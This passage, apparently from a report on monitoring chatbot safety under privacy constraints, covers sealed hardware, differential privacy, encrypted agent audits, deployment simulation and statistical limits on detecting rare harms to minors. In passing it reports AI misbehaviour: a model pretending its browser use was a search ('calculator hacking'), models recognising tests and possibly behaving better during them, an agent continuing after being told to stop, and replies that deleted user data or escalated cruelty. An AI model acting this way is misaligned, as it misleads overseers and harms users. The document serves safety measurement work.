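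All of these methods trust someone to hold the full conversations and add the noise. If that is the developer, its staff can still read everything, and so can an intruder. Ordinary encryption does not solve this. It protects data on a disk and on its way across a network, but a prompt sits in memory as readable text while the model works on it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

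Confidential computing protects the data during that step. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses so that the machine's operators cannot read it. It also produces an attestation, which is a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. An outsider can compile the published source code and check that its fingerprint matches.

Google uses this in Recorder, the app on its Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it works for users who have switched on "Improve for everyone". The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. A key service running in sealed hardware releases the decryption key only to programs on that list, which also run in sealed hardware. There, the software uses a small Gemma model to answer a question about the transcript, such as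 what its topic is. It then counts the answers and adds noise, with ε at 1 in Google's example. Only the noisy totals leave the sealed hardware, and no person can read a transcript at any point.

A chatbot developer could adapt this to look for misbehaviour. Lagzdin and Ramage say that a model inside the sealed hardware can also grade the output of the AI on the phone, for instance the accuracy of its summaries. Such a model could check whether a reply discouraged a child from telling a parent something. The developer can freely change what the model checks for, because the noise protects each person regardless.

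Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as covering a user. The technical account, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), qualifies this by explaining that the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so an analyst who wants to protect a user over a week has to plan carefully when phones upload. Cheu and colleagues were working on a version that would group a user's uploads automatically.

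Attestation proves which program ran, but not that Gemma answered correctly, and outsiders cannot verify that Google deletes the uploads on time. Even with attestation, an attacker may infer something about the contents from side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes. Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet prevent such leaks. They also assume that the chip maker is not colluding with the company running the service.

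The software also needs limits on how much one upload can contribute, but an analyst who cannot see the data cannot judge what those limits should be. The software therefore estimates suitable limits from a fraction of the uploads, aiming for the 83rd percentile, and trims contributions above them. This is sensible for finding popular topics, but in a count of harmful replies, the trimmed uploads may be those containing the most harm.

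### Counting on the device

The data can also stay on the phone. Android's SafetyCore supports features that warn users about unwanted content, using classifiers that run on the device. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) describe Google's plan to measure how well those classifiers work without collecting the content they examine.

Each phone encrypts its own count with a secret key and sends it in a single message. The encryption lets the server add the messages together without reading them, producing an encrypted total. A small committee of other phones holds the hints needed to unlock that total, with noise added, but these can't unlock any single phone's count. Google also runs all this inside sealed hardware. Gascón and Raykova explain that it uses both protections because researchers regularly discover new side channels, and if the hardware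 fails, an intruder should still find only encrypted counts.

A simpler method would be for each phone to add its own noise before sending anything, so that nobody has to trust the server. This does not work for rare events. If a million phones each added noise of scale 1, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of about 1,400, too large to detect the 20 harmful replies. Adding the noise once, to the total, keeps the standard deviation at 1.4.

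Google wants to use the system to measure how many of SafetyCore's warnings are correct. That is difficult when no one can look at the content that triggered a warning. A phone could report whether its user dismissed the warning, but a 13-year-old may dismiss a correct one.

### Encrypted chats with automated checks

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was seriously considering encryption for ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). By November, OpenAI's long-term roadmap included client-side encryption, in which the user's device encrypts the messages. Under the plan, quoted in Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025), automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical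 risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a "small, highly vetted team".

All of OpenAI's examples concern danger from a user or to someone's life. A tutor's advice to skip breakfast would probably not qualify, so the plan would leave OpenAI with little text for studying its model's ordinary failures. The plan also depends on sealed hardware, or something like it, because a model has to read a message to answer it.

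Business customers are getting such protections first. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across many requests from companies whose prompts OpenAI has promised not to keep. When it detects a risk, OpenAI's staff see a category and a severity but none of the text. The customer can read the text and may share it, for instance to appeal. OpenAI makes an exception for images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

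Some conversations are still stored under zero retention. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the system encrypts the conversations that a classifier refers, along with a sample of others, and writes them to the customer's own storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps only an index. According to its guide for developers, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw these terms from a particular customer and have people read flagged content if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

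Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic at first required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It has since planned a programme in which these customers would hold the data themselves. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

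None of this reaches a teenager with a personal account, since OpenAI's scheme excludes the consumer versions of ChatGPT, as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes. It could reach her through a tutoring company that builds on OpenAI's models. That company would then be able to read the harmful reply, while OpenAI, which could retrain the model, would see at most an alert. And there may be no alert, because the system mainly looks for misuse by customers. (OpenAI does mention one kind of misbehaviour, an AI agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.)

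OpenAI is also testing the sealed hardware. On 25 November 2026, Altman announced a pilot with a small group of business customers of Private Inference, which keeps prompts and replies encrypted outside an attested environment (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). In the summary of the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team responsible for such work, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because each new version of a safety check is a new program with a new fingerprint that someone has to inspect.

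### SealCall: auditing an agent under encryption

Sealed hardware decrypts data inside the chip, while homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) use homomorphic encryption to check AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by calling tools such as email or a calendar. For example, a school's agent that has permission to send parents a timetable might be about to send them a counsellor's notes instead. An outside auditor could catch this, but would normally have to see the notes.

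In the SealCall system, a controller on the user's side intercepts each tool call before it happens. It turns the user's instructions, the proposed call and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts the list. The auditor calculates how similar the encrypted list is to encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns the results, which it cannot read. The controller decrypts them and blocks the call if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold.

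Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed calls, 535 of them unsafe. It wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe calls, or about 80 of 717. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe calls it catches with the share of the calls it flags that are unsafe, was 0.840 out of a possible 1. Together these figures imply that SealCall caught roughly 446 of the 535 unsafe calls.

The encrypted calculation led to the same decision as the unencrypted one in all 760 comparisons, and it took 0.176 seconds per call in a representative set-up. The choice of method affected performance more than encryption did. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, scored 0.913 on the same inputs and also ran faster under encryption.

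Other results suggest that SealCall was poor at detecting whether the agent had permission, which is the whole question in the school example. At a stricter threshold it scored 0.812, while a classifier that saw only the name of the tool scored 0.846. Luo and colleagues also built 80 scenarios, each with four versions in which the proposed call stayed the same and only the user's authorisation changed. SealCall never got all four versions of a scenario right.

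Unsafe calls made up 43% of the test but would be far rarer in real use. If one call in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, more than 99% of the calls SealCall blocked would be harmless.

### Who has to be trusted

| Method | What the developer or auditor can see | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Urania and DP-SPIN | The full logs, if the developer runs the system itself. Readers of its reports see noisy results | The developer's staff and its security |
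| Recorder's sealed hardware | Noisy totals | The chip maker, the absence of side channels, and outsiders who check the published code |
| SafetyCore's encrypted counting | Noisy totals | The software on the phone, and the committee of other phones |
| Private Safety Processing | The category and severity of an alert | The customer that holds the text, and OpenAI's automated checks |
| SealCall | Encrypted numbers | The controller, and an auditor that follows the agreed procedure |

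The second and third arrangements are much safer for a child than a company's promise that only authorised staff will look at transcripts. Bondu made such a promise, but anyone with a Google account could open its console. If the console had shown only noisy totals, it would have exposed no transcripts.

### When nobody can open the record

Suppose the maths tutor switched to a system like Recorder's to count, each month, the replies that discouraged a child from telling a parent something. With the middle threshold from the earlier example, the count would be about 1,018, nearly all false alarms. The noise would change the count by only one or two, but nobody could read a sample of the replies to discover the much larger error from false alarms.

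An investigator would normally follow up a worrying number with more questions, such as whether the children were under 13, whether the conversations were long, and whether the replies began with the latest version of the model. But each question uses up some of the privacy budget. If ten questions about the same conversations shared an ε of 1, the noise in each answer would have a standard deviation of 14, which is too much when there are only 20 cases. Google's example policy is stricter and lets the software use each upload in only one result. The investigator would have to wait for new conversations, which would help only if the failure was still happening.

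Testing a fix also becomes harder. Sealed hardware could in principle run old conversations through a revised model and release only the new count, but only if it had kept those conversations. Google's Private AI Compute, a sealed service for running its larger models, discards inputs and results as soon as the user's session ends, according to The Hacker News (2025). Deleting this data protects users from later intruders but also leaves later investigators with nothing to examine.

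Nobody could use a differentially private count to help the girl herself, either, because it cannot reveal which child received the advice. Any warning to her parents would have to come from separate software on her device or inside the sealed system, and the family would have to find any mistake that software made.

Some of these losses can be avoided if someone outside the developer holds the key. Under Private Safety Processing, the tutoring company could open a flagged conversation and send OpenAI the model's reply without the girl's words, but only within 30 days. If her mother complained in the sixth week, OpenAI might still have the alert's category, but the encrypted copy of the conversation would have expired.

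## What partial visibility lets a developer conclude

A developer that can examine only some conversations has to infer what happened in the rest. Examining more conversations makes the inference more accurate if the sample is random, but does not help if the sample excludes particular users. The published studies of chatbot use leave out many children and students.

### Who is missing from the main studies

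*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) replayed old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's next model would misbehave. Other large studies mostly describe what people use chatbots for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages by topic and purpose, and OpenAI continues that work in its Signals dataset. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with 37.5 million conversations from Microsoft's Copilot. The table also includes Anthropic's 2026 pilot with three outside research groups.

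| Study | Minors | Education accounts | Users who opted out of model training | Deleted chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, ChatGPT | Not stated | Not stated, but probably left out | Left out | Not stated |
| Chatterji and colleagues, and Signals | Left out | Left out, since both cover only personal plans | Left out of Signals | Left out of Signals |
| Anthropic, 2026 pilot | Not stated, but the app's terms exclude them | Apparently left out, since the pilot covered only Free, Pro and Max plans | Left out for Claude Code, not stated for Claude.ai | Not stated |
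| Costa-Gomes and colleagues, Copilot | Not stated | Left out | Not stated | Not stated |

David Deming, a Harvard economist who worked on the ChatGPT study, told Harvard Gazette (2025) that the study excluded minors. OpenAI's Signals data leaves out anyone who reports an age under 18, according to *Download data and methodology*. It also leaves out deactivated and banned accounts, so it would have omitted the Tumbler Ridge attacker's banned account. *Signals individual data* (2026), which OpenAI updated in October, still covers only personal plans.

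These exclusions rely on the age users give. A 14-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult in Signals. The same can happen at Anthropic, because Claude also relied on self-reported age when Common Sense Media (2026) reviewed it.

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. This probably excludes ChatGPT Edu, where training is off by default. The sample may include many teenagers, since the setting that allows training is on by default for accounts linked to a parent's, but the published results do not show how many. The study also left out temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. If uploaded photographs count as attachments, it would have left out a conversation like Adam Raine's last one.

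Costa-Gomes and colleagues write that random sampling makes their conversations "representative of Copilot usage", but the sample represents only the traffic it was drawn from, which excluded anyone signed in with a company or school account. Some school subjects became less common over the summer, which suggests that pupils or students were using personal accounts, but nobody can tell how many of them were minors.

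Outsiders cannot easily check any of these figures. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, on the usage reports that AI companies publish: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose a girl told a chatbot last month that she felt sick before tests. Software first removes identifying details from the conversation. Deployment Simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested, then keeps everything up to and including her message and has an unreleased model write a new reply. By repeating this with a large random sample of messages, OpenAI can preview how the new model would answer its actual users.

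An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded. Another model, the grader, checks each reply against 20 known categories. Eleven cover forbidden content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and nine cover conduct, such as fabricating facts or lying about tool use. The share of replies in each category is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real replies, so OpenAI can compare the forecast with the result. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

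These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. The baseline, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got it right in 7. Three of the baseline's six misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one failed on any prompt.

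A developer only learns after the release which changes were large, so the figures for all changes are a fairer guide to how far it can trust a forecast. The simulation predicted 20 of the 27 changes correctly, and the baseline predicted 16.

Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, the researchers had also registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat simply assuming that each rate would stay the same. The data did not support this hypothesis. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

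OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median prediction error of a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer, but it roughly tripled. In a retrospective test, the audit would have discovered the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. A developer could therefore have used the method to find this failure, but not to predict reliably how common it would be.

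Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Such differences matter for teenagers, who now get their own version of ChatGPT. Replaying their messages through the adult version would poorly predict the replies they will receive.

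The error on emotional reliance is smaller but more worrying for young users. The forecast was for a slight fall in the rate of replies that encourage harmful dependency on the chatbot, but the rate rose to two and a half times the previous model's. Dependency may build up over many messages, and the simulation generates only one reply, but simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in the researchers' early experiments.

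Real conversations have an advantage over invented tests because models often recognise a test and may behave better during it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell the two apart, it identified at least 98.9% of the material from each group of standard tests. It mistook only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones for tests. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests were requests for help with school assignments. A model that behaves better during tests might therefore behave unusually well when it helps with homework, and worse when the same pupil asks about something else.

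Rates also changed from week to week while the model stayed the same. At the median, these weekly changes were larger than the changes between models, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks. Rates on a service for pupils may vary even more between term and holidays, so conversations from August could be a poor basis for predicting rates in September.

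OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The harmful reply in the hypothetical service is rarer than that. It appears in one in 50,000 of minors' conversations, which is one in 500,000 replies if a conversation has ten replies on average. In a sample that mixes minors with nine times as many adults, who receive it less often, the rate would be about one in 2.6 million.

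The audit has a similar limit. It found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which the researchers take as evidence that no such behaviour occurred in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. This assumes the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000. They acknowledge that the evidence for its sensitivity comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

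### Looking for users who become upset

A developer can also use people's reactions to find failures that nobody has defined. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has a model read past conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for places where the user's mood gets worse. The model then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, rates how serious it was, and groups similar problems.

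Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT wrote spreadsheet code that deleted all of a user's data, and the mistake became visible only when the user came back to complain. In another, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and went along with requests for harsher and harsher tactics. The search found this conversation because the user became anxious, but the rule ChatGPT broke was meant to protect the girl.

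If violations are twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsens as in other conversations, a safety team can use worsening mood to decide what to read first. Most violations will still be in the other conversations, though. If moods worsen in 5% of conversations, those conversations will contain just under 10% of the violations.

The method probably works least well when the user welcomes the harmful advice. For example, a girl whose tutor tells her not to worry her mother may feel relieved. The thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest this is a common problem. Sheahan reports that the model sometimes identified faults that users had apparently not noticed, but the users' mood had already changed in the conversations it reviewed.

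In OpenAI's tests, the more capable GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer examines n randomly chosen conversations and finds no harmful replies. If p is the share of all conversations that contain one, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is very close to 3/n, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For example, after finding no harmful replies in 10,000 conversations, the developer can rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000 with the same confidence.

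In the hypothetical service, 10,000 conversations are 1% of what minors produce in a month. At the true rate of 1 in 50,000, a sample of that size contains 0.2 harmful replies on average and has an 82% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the developer can conclude only that minors probably received fewer than 300 harmful replies that month, when the real number was 20.

| Share of minors' conversations examined | Number | Chance of finding no case | Upper limit on the month's cases if it finds none |
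|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 82% | 300 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 37% | 60 |
| 15% | 150,000 | 5% | 20 |

These limits assume that the developer recognises every case it looks at. If its classifier catches only 60% of cases, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n, and 10,000 apparently clean conversations are compatible with 500 cases in the month. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, but forty conversations with one girl provide less evidence about the model than one conversation with each of forty girls.

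Only conversations with the group in question count towards the sample size for that group. If 1% of a million sampled conversations are with children under 13, the sample size for those children is 10,000. If the developer has not recorded ages, it does not know the sample size.

### When the missing conversations are different

The 3/n limit accounts for sampling error, but not for users whose conversations the developer cannot see. Let s be the share of conversations the developer can examine, and r the share of those that contain a harmful reply. The visible conversations contribute sr to the overall rate. The remaining 1 − s might contain no harmful replies or might all contain one, so the overall rate lies between sr and sr + 1 − s.

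Suppose the developer of the hypothetical service can see all 9,000,000 adult conversations but none of the 1,000,000 with minors, so that s is 0.9. Adults receive the harmful reply in 1 of 500,000 conversations. The overall rate could then be anything from about 0.0002% to just over 10%. The upper figure is implausible, but the developer cannot rule it out from the logs, and collecting another year of adults' conversations would not narrow the range.

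The developer could narrow this range by assuming that the unseen conversations are at most k times as bad as the visible ones. The upper limit then falls to r(s + k(1 − s)). If k is 10, the limit is 1.9r, or about 1 in 263,000, which happens to be the true overall rate in this example. But the developer would have to get the figure of 10 from somewhere other than its logs.

For minors alone, s is 0. The range then runs from 0% to 100%, and there is no visible rate to multiply by k, so a developer cannot estimate from the logs alone how often the model harms minors. A company that keeps no record of its conversations with children under 13 has this problem for that age group.

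Even a small gap matters if the harm makes a conversation more likely to be missing. Suppose minors delete 5% of their ordinary conversations but half of those with the harmful reply, because they don't want a parent to find them. The developer still has about 950,000 conversations, but only 10 of the 20 cases. It calculates a rate of 1 in 95,000, which underestimates the true rate by almost half. Deletions would distort a count of recipe requests much less, because users have little reason to hide them.

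A developer might try to make up for the conversations its staff may not read by running a classifier on everyone's conversations and comparing the share it flags in each group. With the middle threshold from the earlier example, the classifier would flag about 1,018 of every million conversations with minors and 1,002 of every million with adults. Nearly all of these flags are false alarms, so the two rates are almost equal even though minors receive the harmful reply ten times as often.

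### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

If the developer knows how often its classifier is wrong, it can estimate the true number of cases from the number of flags. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the developer expects, and the denominator adjusts for the cases the classifier misses. With 1,018 flags in a million conversations, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the numerator is 0.000018 and the denominator is 0.899. Dividing the two gives 0.00002, or 20 cases, which is correct.

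The answer comes out neatly because 1,018 is the average number of flags. The actual number of false alarms varies by chance, so in 95% of months the estimate would fall between about −50 and 90. A developer that got an estimate of −50 could conclude only that something had gone wrong.

The calculation is also extremely sensitive to the specificity. Suppose the developer measured 99.9% on adults, and the true figure for minors is slightly different:

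| True specificity for minors | Average number of flags | Estimated cases if the developer assumes 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.91% | 918 | −91 |
| 99.90% | 1,018 | 20 |
| 99.89% | 1,118 | 131 |

A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point in the false positive rate is enough to make the estimate useless, and the real difference between adults and minors could easily be larger. Teenagers say they are dying of embarrassment and write essays about *Romeo and Juliet*, either of which could trigger a false alarm. Homework set off many of Gaggle's alerts in Kansas. Sensitivity may also differ, because a frightened nine-year-old may say only that her stomach hurts.

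Whether a reply counts as harmful also depends on the user's age. OpenAI restricts some content on accounts it believes belong to minors, including romantic role play, viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour, and the promotion of unhealthy dieting. A grader that applies the adult rules may pass a reply that breaks the rules for teenagers.

To measure the specificity for minors to within a hundredth of a percentage point, the developer would have to check about 380,000 of their harmless conversations. It takes much less work to read the 1,018 flagged ones and find the 18 real cases. The developer can then divide 18 by the sensitivity of 90% to get 20 cases in total, without knowing the specificity. It still needs the right sensitivity. If the classifier catches only 60% of cases involving minors, reviewers will find 12 and the developer, still assuming 90%, will estimate 13 instead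 of 20. But that error is far smaller than those in the table, so permission to read flagged text helps the developer much more than a better formula.

The correction works well for common problems. If 1,500 of the million conversations contained signs of suicidal planning, the estimate would usually be within about 105 of the true number. An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the specificity would change the estimate by only 111.

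Classifier errors also limit what a developer can conclude from Deployment Simulation. OpenAI uses the same graders before and after a release, so a grader that misses half of the cases where a model encourages secrecy will miss about half both times. The forecast can match the observed rate even though both are about half the true rate. A match shows that the simulation resembles the live service, but not that the grader is accurate.

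### Whether adults are a fair guide to minors

A developer with few conversations from minors can reasonably use adult conversations to learn about some failures when the same model answers both groups. A model that invents the date of a battle for a 40-year-old will probably do the same for a 14-year-old. Harvard Gazette reports that, among adult ChatGPT users, those aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of the messages. Their conversations are probably a fair guide to those of 17-year-olds, but not to those of a six-year-old with a talking toy.

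The argument is much weaker for failures that depend on the user being a child. Few adults ask a chatbot whether to hide something from a parent they live with, so a model could give terrible advice on that question for months without any sign of it in adults' logs. The developer may also use different instructions and filters with the same model when the user is a teenager. If a change to these introduces a fault, only teenagers will encounter it.

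Developers can partly adjust for such differences. In the hypothetical service, at the adult rate of 1 in 500,000, minors' 1,000,000 conversations would include 2 harmful replies. Suppose all the adult cases come from conversations about emotional problems, which make up 5% of adults' conversations and 12% of minors'. Adjusting for this difference raises the estimate to about 5, but the true number is 20. The adjustment accounts for how often minors raise the subject, but not for the model answering them differently when they do, or for minors having parents to hide things from.

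None of the studies in the first table compares failure rates for minors and adults, so they offer no direct evidence on how well adults' rates apply to minors. A developer could test this with a common failure, such as fabricated facts, which appeared in about 0.32% of GPT-5.4's replies. If the rate were the same for minors, 10,000 replies to them would contain about 32 fabrications, and a count below 21 or above 44 would suggest a real difference. The developer would need parents' permission to include children under 13, and families who agree may not be typical. Even if the rates of fabricated facts matched, the rates of encouraging secrecy could still differ.

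Adults' conversations are most useful as a warning about risks to children. If a new model is more likely than the old one to discourage adults from seeking help, its developer has good reason to keep it away from children until the cause is understood. An improvement among adults is much weaker grounds for releasing the model to children, because the faults that mainly affect children may not have changed.

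## Comparing treatment of groups without recording who belongs to them

A service that checks ages can compare how its model treats minors and adults, but few services know their users' ethnicity, disabilities or illnesses. This is partly because the GDPR treats these as special-category data and requires an extra justification for holding them. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether its model gives one of these groups worse answers.

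Such gaps do occur. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models answered less accurately when a profile described the user as less educated or less fluent in English. An average can hide a gap like this, and can even improve while the gap widens. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, 50,000 of them with members of one ethnic minority, and its developer replaces the model:

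| Conversations with a wrong answer | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (50,000 conversations) | 2,000 (4%) | 3,000 (6%) |
| Everyone else (950,000) | 19,000 (2%) | 17,100 (1.8%) |
| All users | 21,000 (2.1%) | 20,100 (2.01%) |

The new model makes fewer mistakes overall, but its error rate for the minority has risen by half. A developer that sees only the bottom row will miss that increase.

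### Relying on users to say who they are

The simplest solution is to ask people which groups they belong to. About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). In the example above, 6% of the minority's conversations would be 3,000, easily enough to tell an error rate of 4% from one of 2%. A larger problem than sample size is that people who answer such surveys differ from those who don't. LinkedIn's statistical correction for this got the direction of the bias right but did not reliably estimate its size.

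Chatbot users often mention an illness or disability without being asked, so a developer could compare the answers they get with those everyone else gets. But what they mention is also part of the model's input and may change its answer.

In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for eating disorders. They put 97 questions from an online forum for people with these disorders to three open-weight models, Gemma, GLM and Qwen. Each model answered every question once without a user profile and 16 times with a short invented one. Each profile gave two of three facts (race, gender and body mass index), and 70% also indicated an eating disorder. Another model, Claude, graded the answers for seven kinds of risk, such as helping someone conceal symptoms.

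An explicit sign of an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 percentage points. High-risk answers were about twice as common when the question came without a profile, even though the questions often contained the forum's jargon. Race, gender and body mass index also affected safety, with body mass index having by far the largest effect. Wang and colleagues think the models may rely on the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women, which would leave other patients less protected.

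The study covers single replies to invented profiles, so it can't measure how often real patients get unsafe advice, but it does show how a comparison based on disclosure could mislead. A developer might find that users who mention an eating disorder get safer answers than everyone else, without noticing that the comparison group includes patients who don't mention theirs and get riskier answers.

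Disclosure can also make answers worse. In *AccessEval* (2025), the quality of models' responses fell by more than 42% when a question mentioned a mobility impairment.

### Guessing from names and addresses

If users don't state their ethnicity, a developer can estimate it. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), began in research on healthcare disparities. It combines census figures on surnames with census figures on where people live:

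Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s the person's surname and g the area. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to a minority and 60% to the majority, and 6 in 10,000 members of the minority live in a given area, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the majority. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a ratio of 2.4 to 0.6, so someone with that surname in that area has an 80% chance of belonging to the minority. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which is often false.

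A developer can avoid assigning this person to either group by counting 80% of her result towards the minority's average and 20% towards the majority's. But this makes the groups look more alike than they are. In the example with the old model, suppose the method gives 50,000 users a 50% chance of belonging to the minority and everyone else a chance of about 2.6%. Suppose also that these chances are exactly right, that each user has one conversation, and that members of the minority get equally poor answers whatever their surname. The weighted error rates are then about 2.5% for the minority and 2.1% for the rest, so the method misses more than three-quarters of the gap between the true rates of 4% and 2%.

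Assigning each person to their most likely group causes similar problems. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that this method shrinks estimated disparities towards the majority group even when most of the guesses are right. The method can also show a gap where none exists, if the wrong guesses fall mainly on people whom the system serves badly for some other reason.

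A gap can even vanish completely. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that equal treatment of the guessed groups does not imply equal treatment of the real ones. A simple case has four areas with equal numbers of users:

| Area | Users who belong to the minority | Guess for everyone there | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Minority | 4% |
| B | 60% | Minority | 2% |
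| C | 40% | Majority | 4% |
| D | 10% | Majority | 2% |

Both guessed groups have an error rate of 3%, but if the model treats everyone within an area alike, the real rates are 3.3% for the minority and 2.7% for the majority.

None of this helps with illness or disability, which surnames don't predict.

### Guessing from the way people write

A chatbot's developer also has users' messages and could estimate ethnicity from them, much as some services estimate age. It could instead write test questions in different dialects or under different names and compare the answers, which requires no user data. Both approaches depend on how well language or names indicate group membership.

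*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts and three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts were questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else had broken the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race. The researchers signalled race through a first name, African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation, or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male".

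They then measured how each signal shifted a model's answers compared with no signal. The kind of signal mattered more than the group. For the same kind of signal, the shifts for Black and white users were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.98. For the same group under different kinds of signal, the correlation was only about 0.66. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers under some signals and less favourable answers under others, so a developer that tested only one signal could get the direction of the bias wrong.

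Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found a similar split in two smaller models. Saying the user was Black made refusals more common, while writing the instruction in African American Vernacular English made them very rare. Replies to instructions in the dialect were also less sanitised, especially on politics and religion, so the lower refusal rate was not simply a sign of better service.

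For some purposes, the developer may not need to guess ethnicity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that dialect may be the most important feature when auditing software that detects toxic language. The same could hold for a chatbot that misunderstands certain speakers. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often with real participants who spoke African American Vernacular English than with those who spoke Standard American English. A developer could compare dialects in its logs to look for a similar gap, without guessing anyone's race. The result would describe speakers of the dialect, many of whom may not be Black, and would leave out Black users who write standard English.

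### Bounds from two datasets

Instead of guessing, a more cautious developer can calculate the range of gaps between groups that its data allow. Its logs might give the error rate in each area, and a census gives the area's ethnic makeup. Neither source links ethnicity to errors, but together they limit how large or small the gap in error rates could be.

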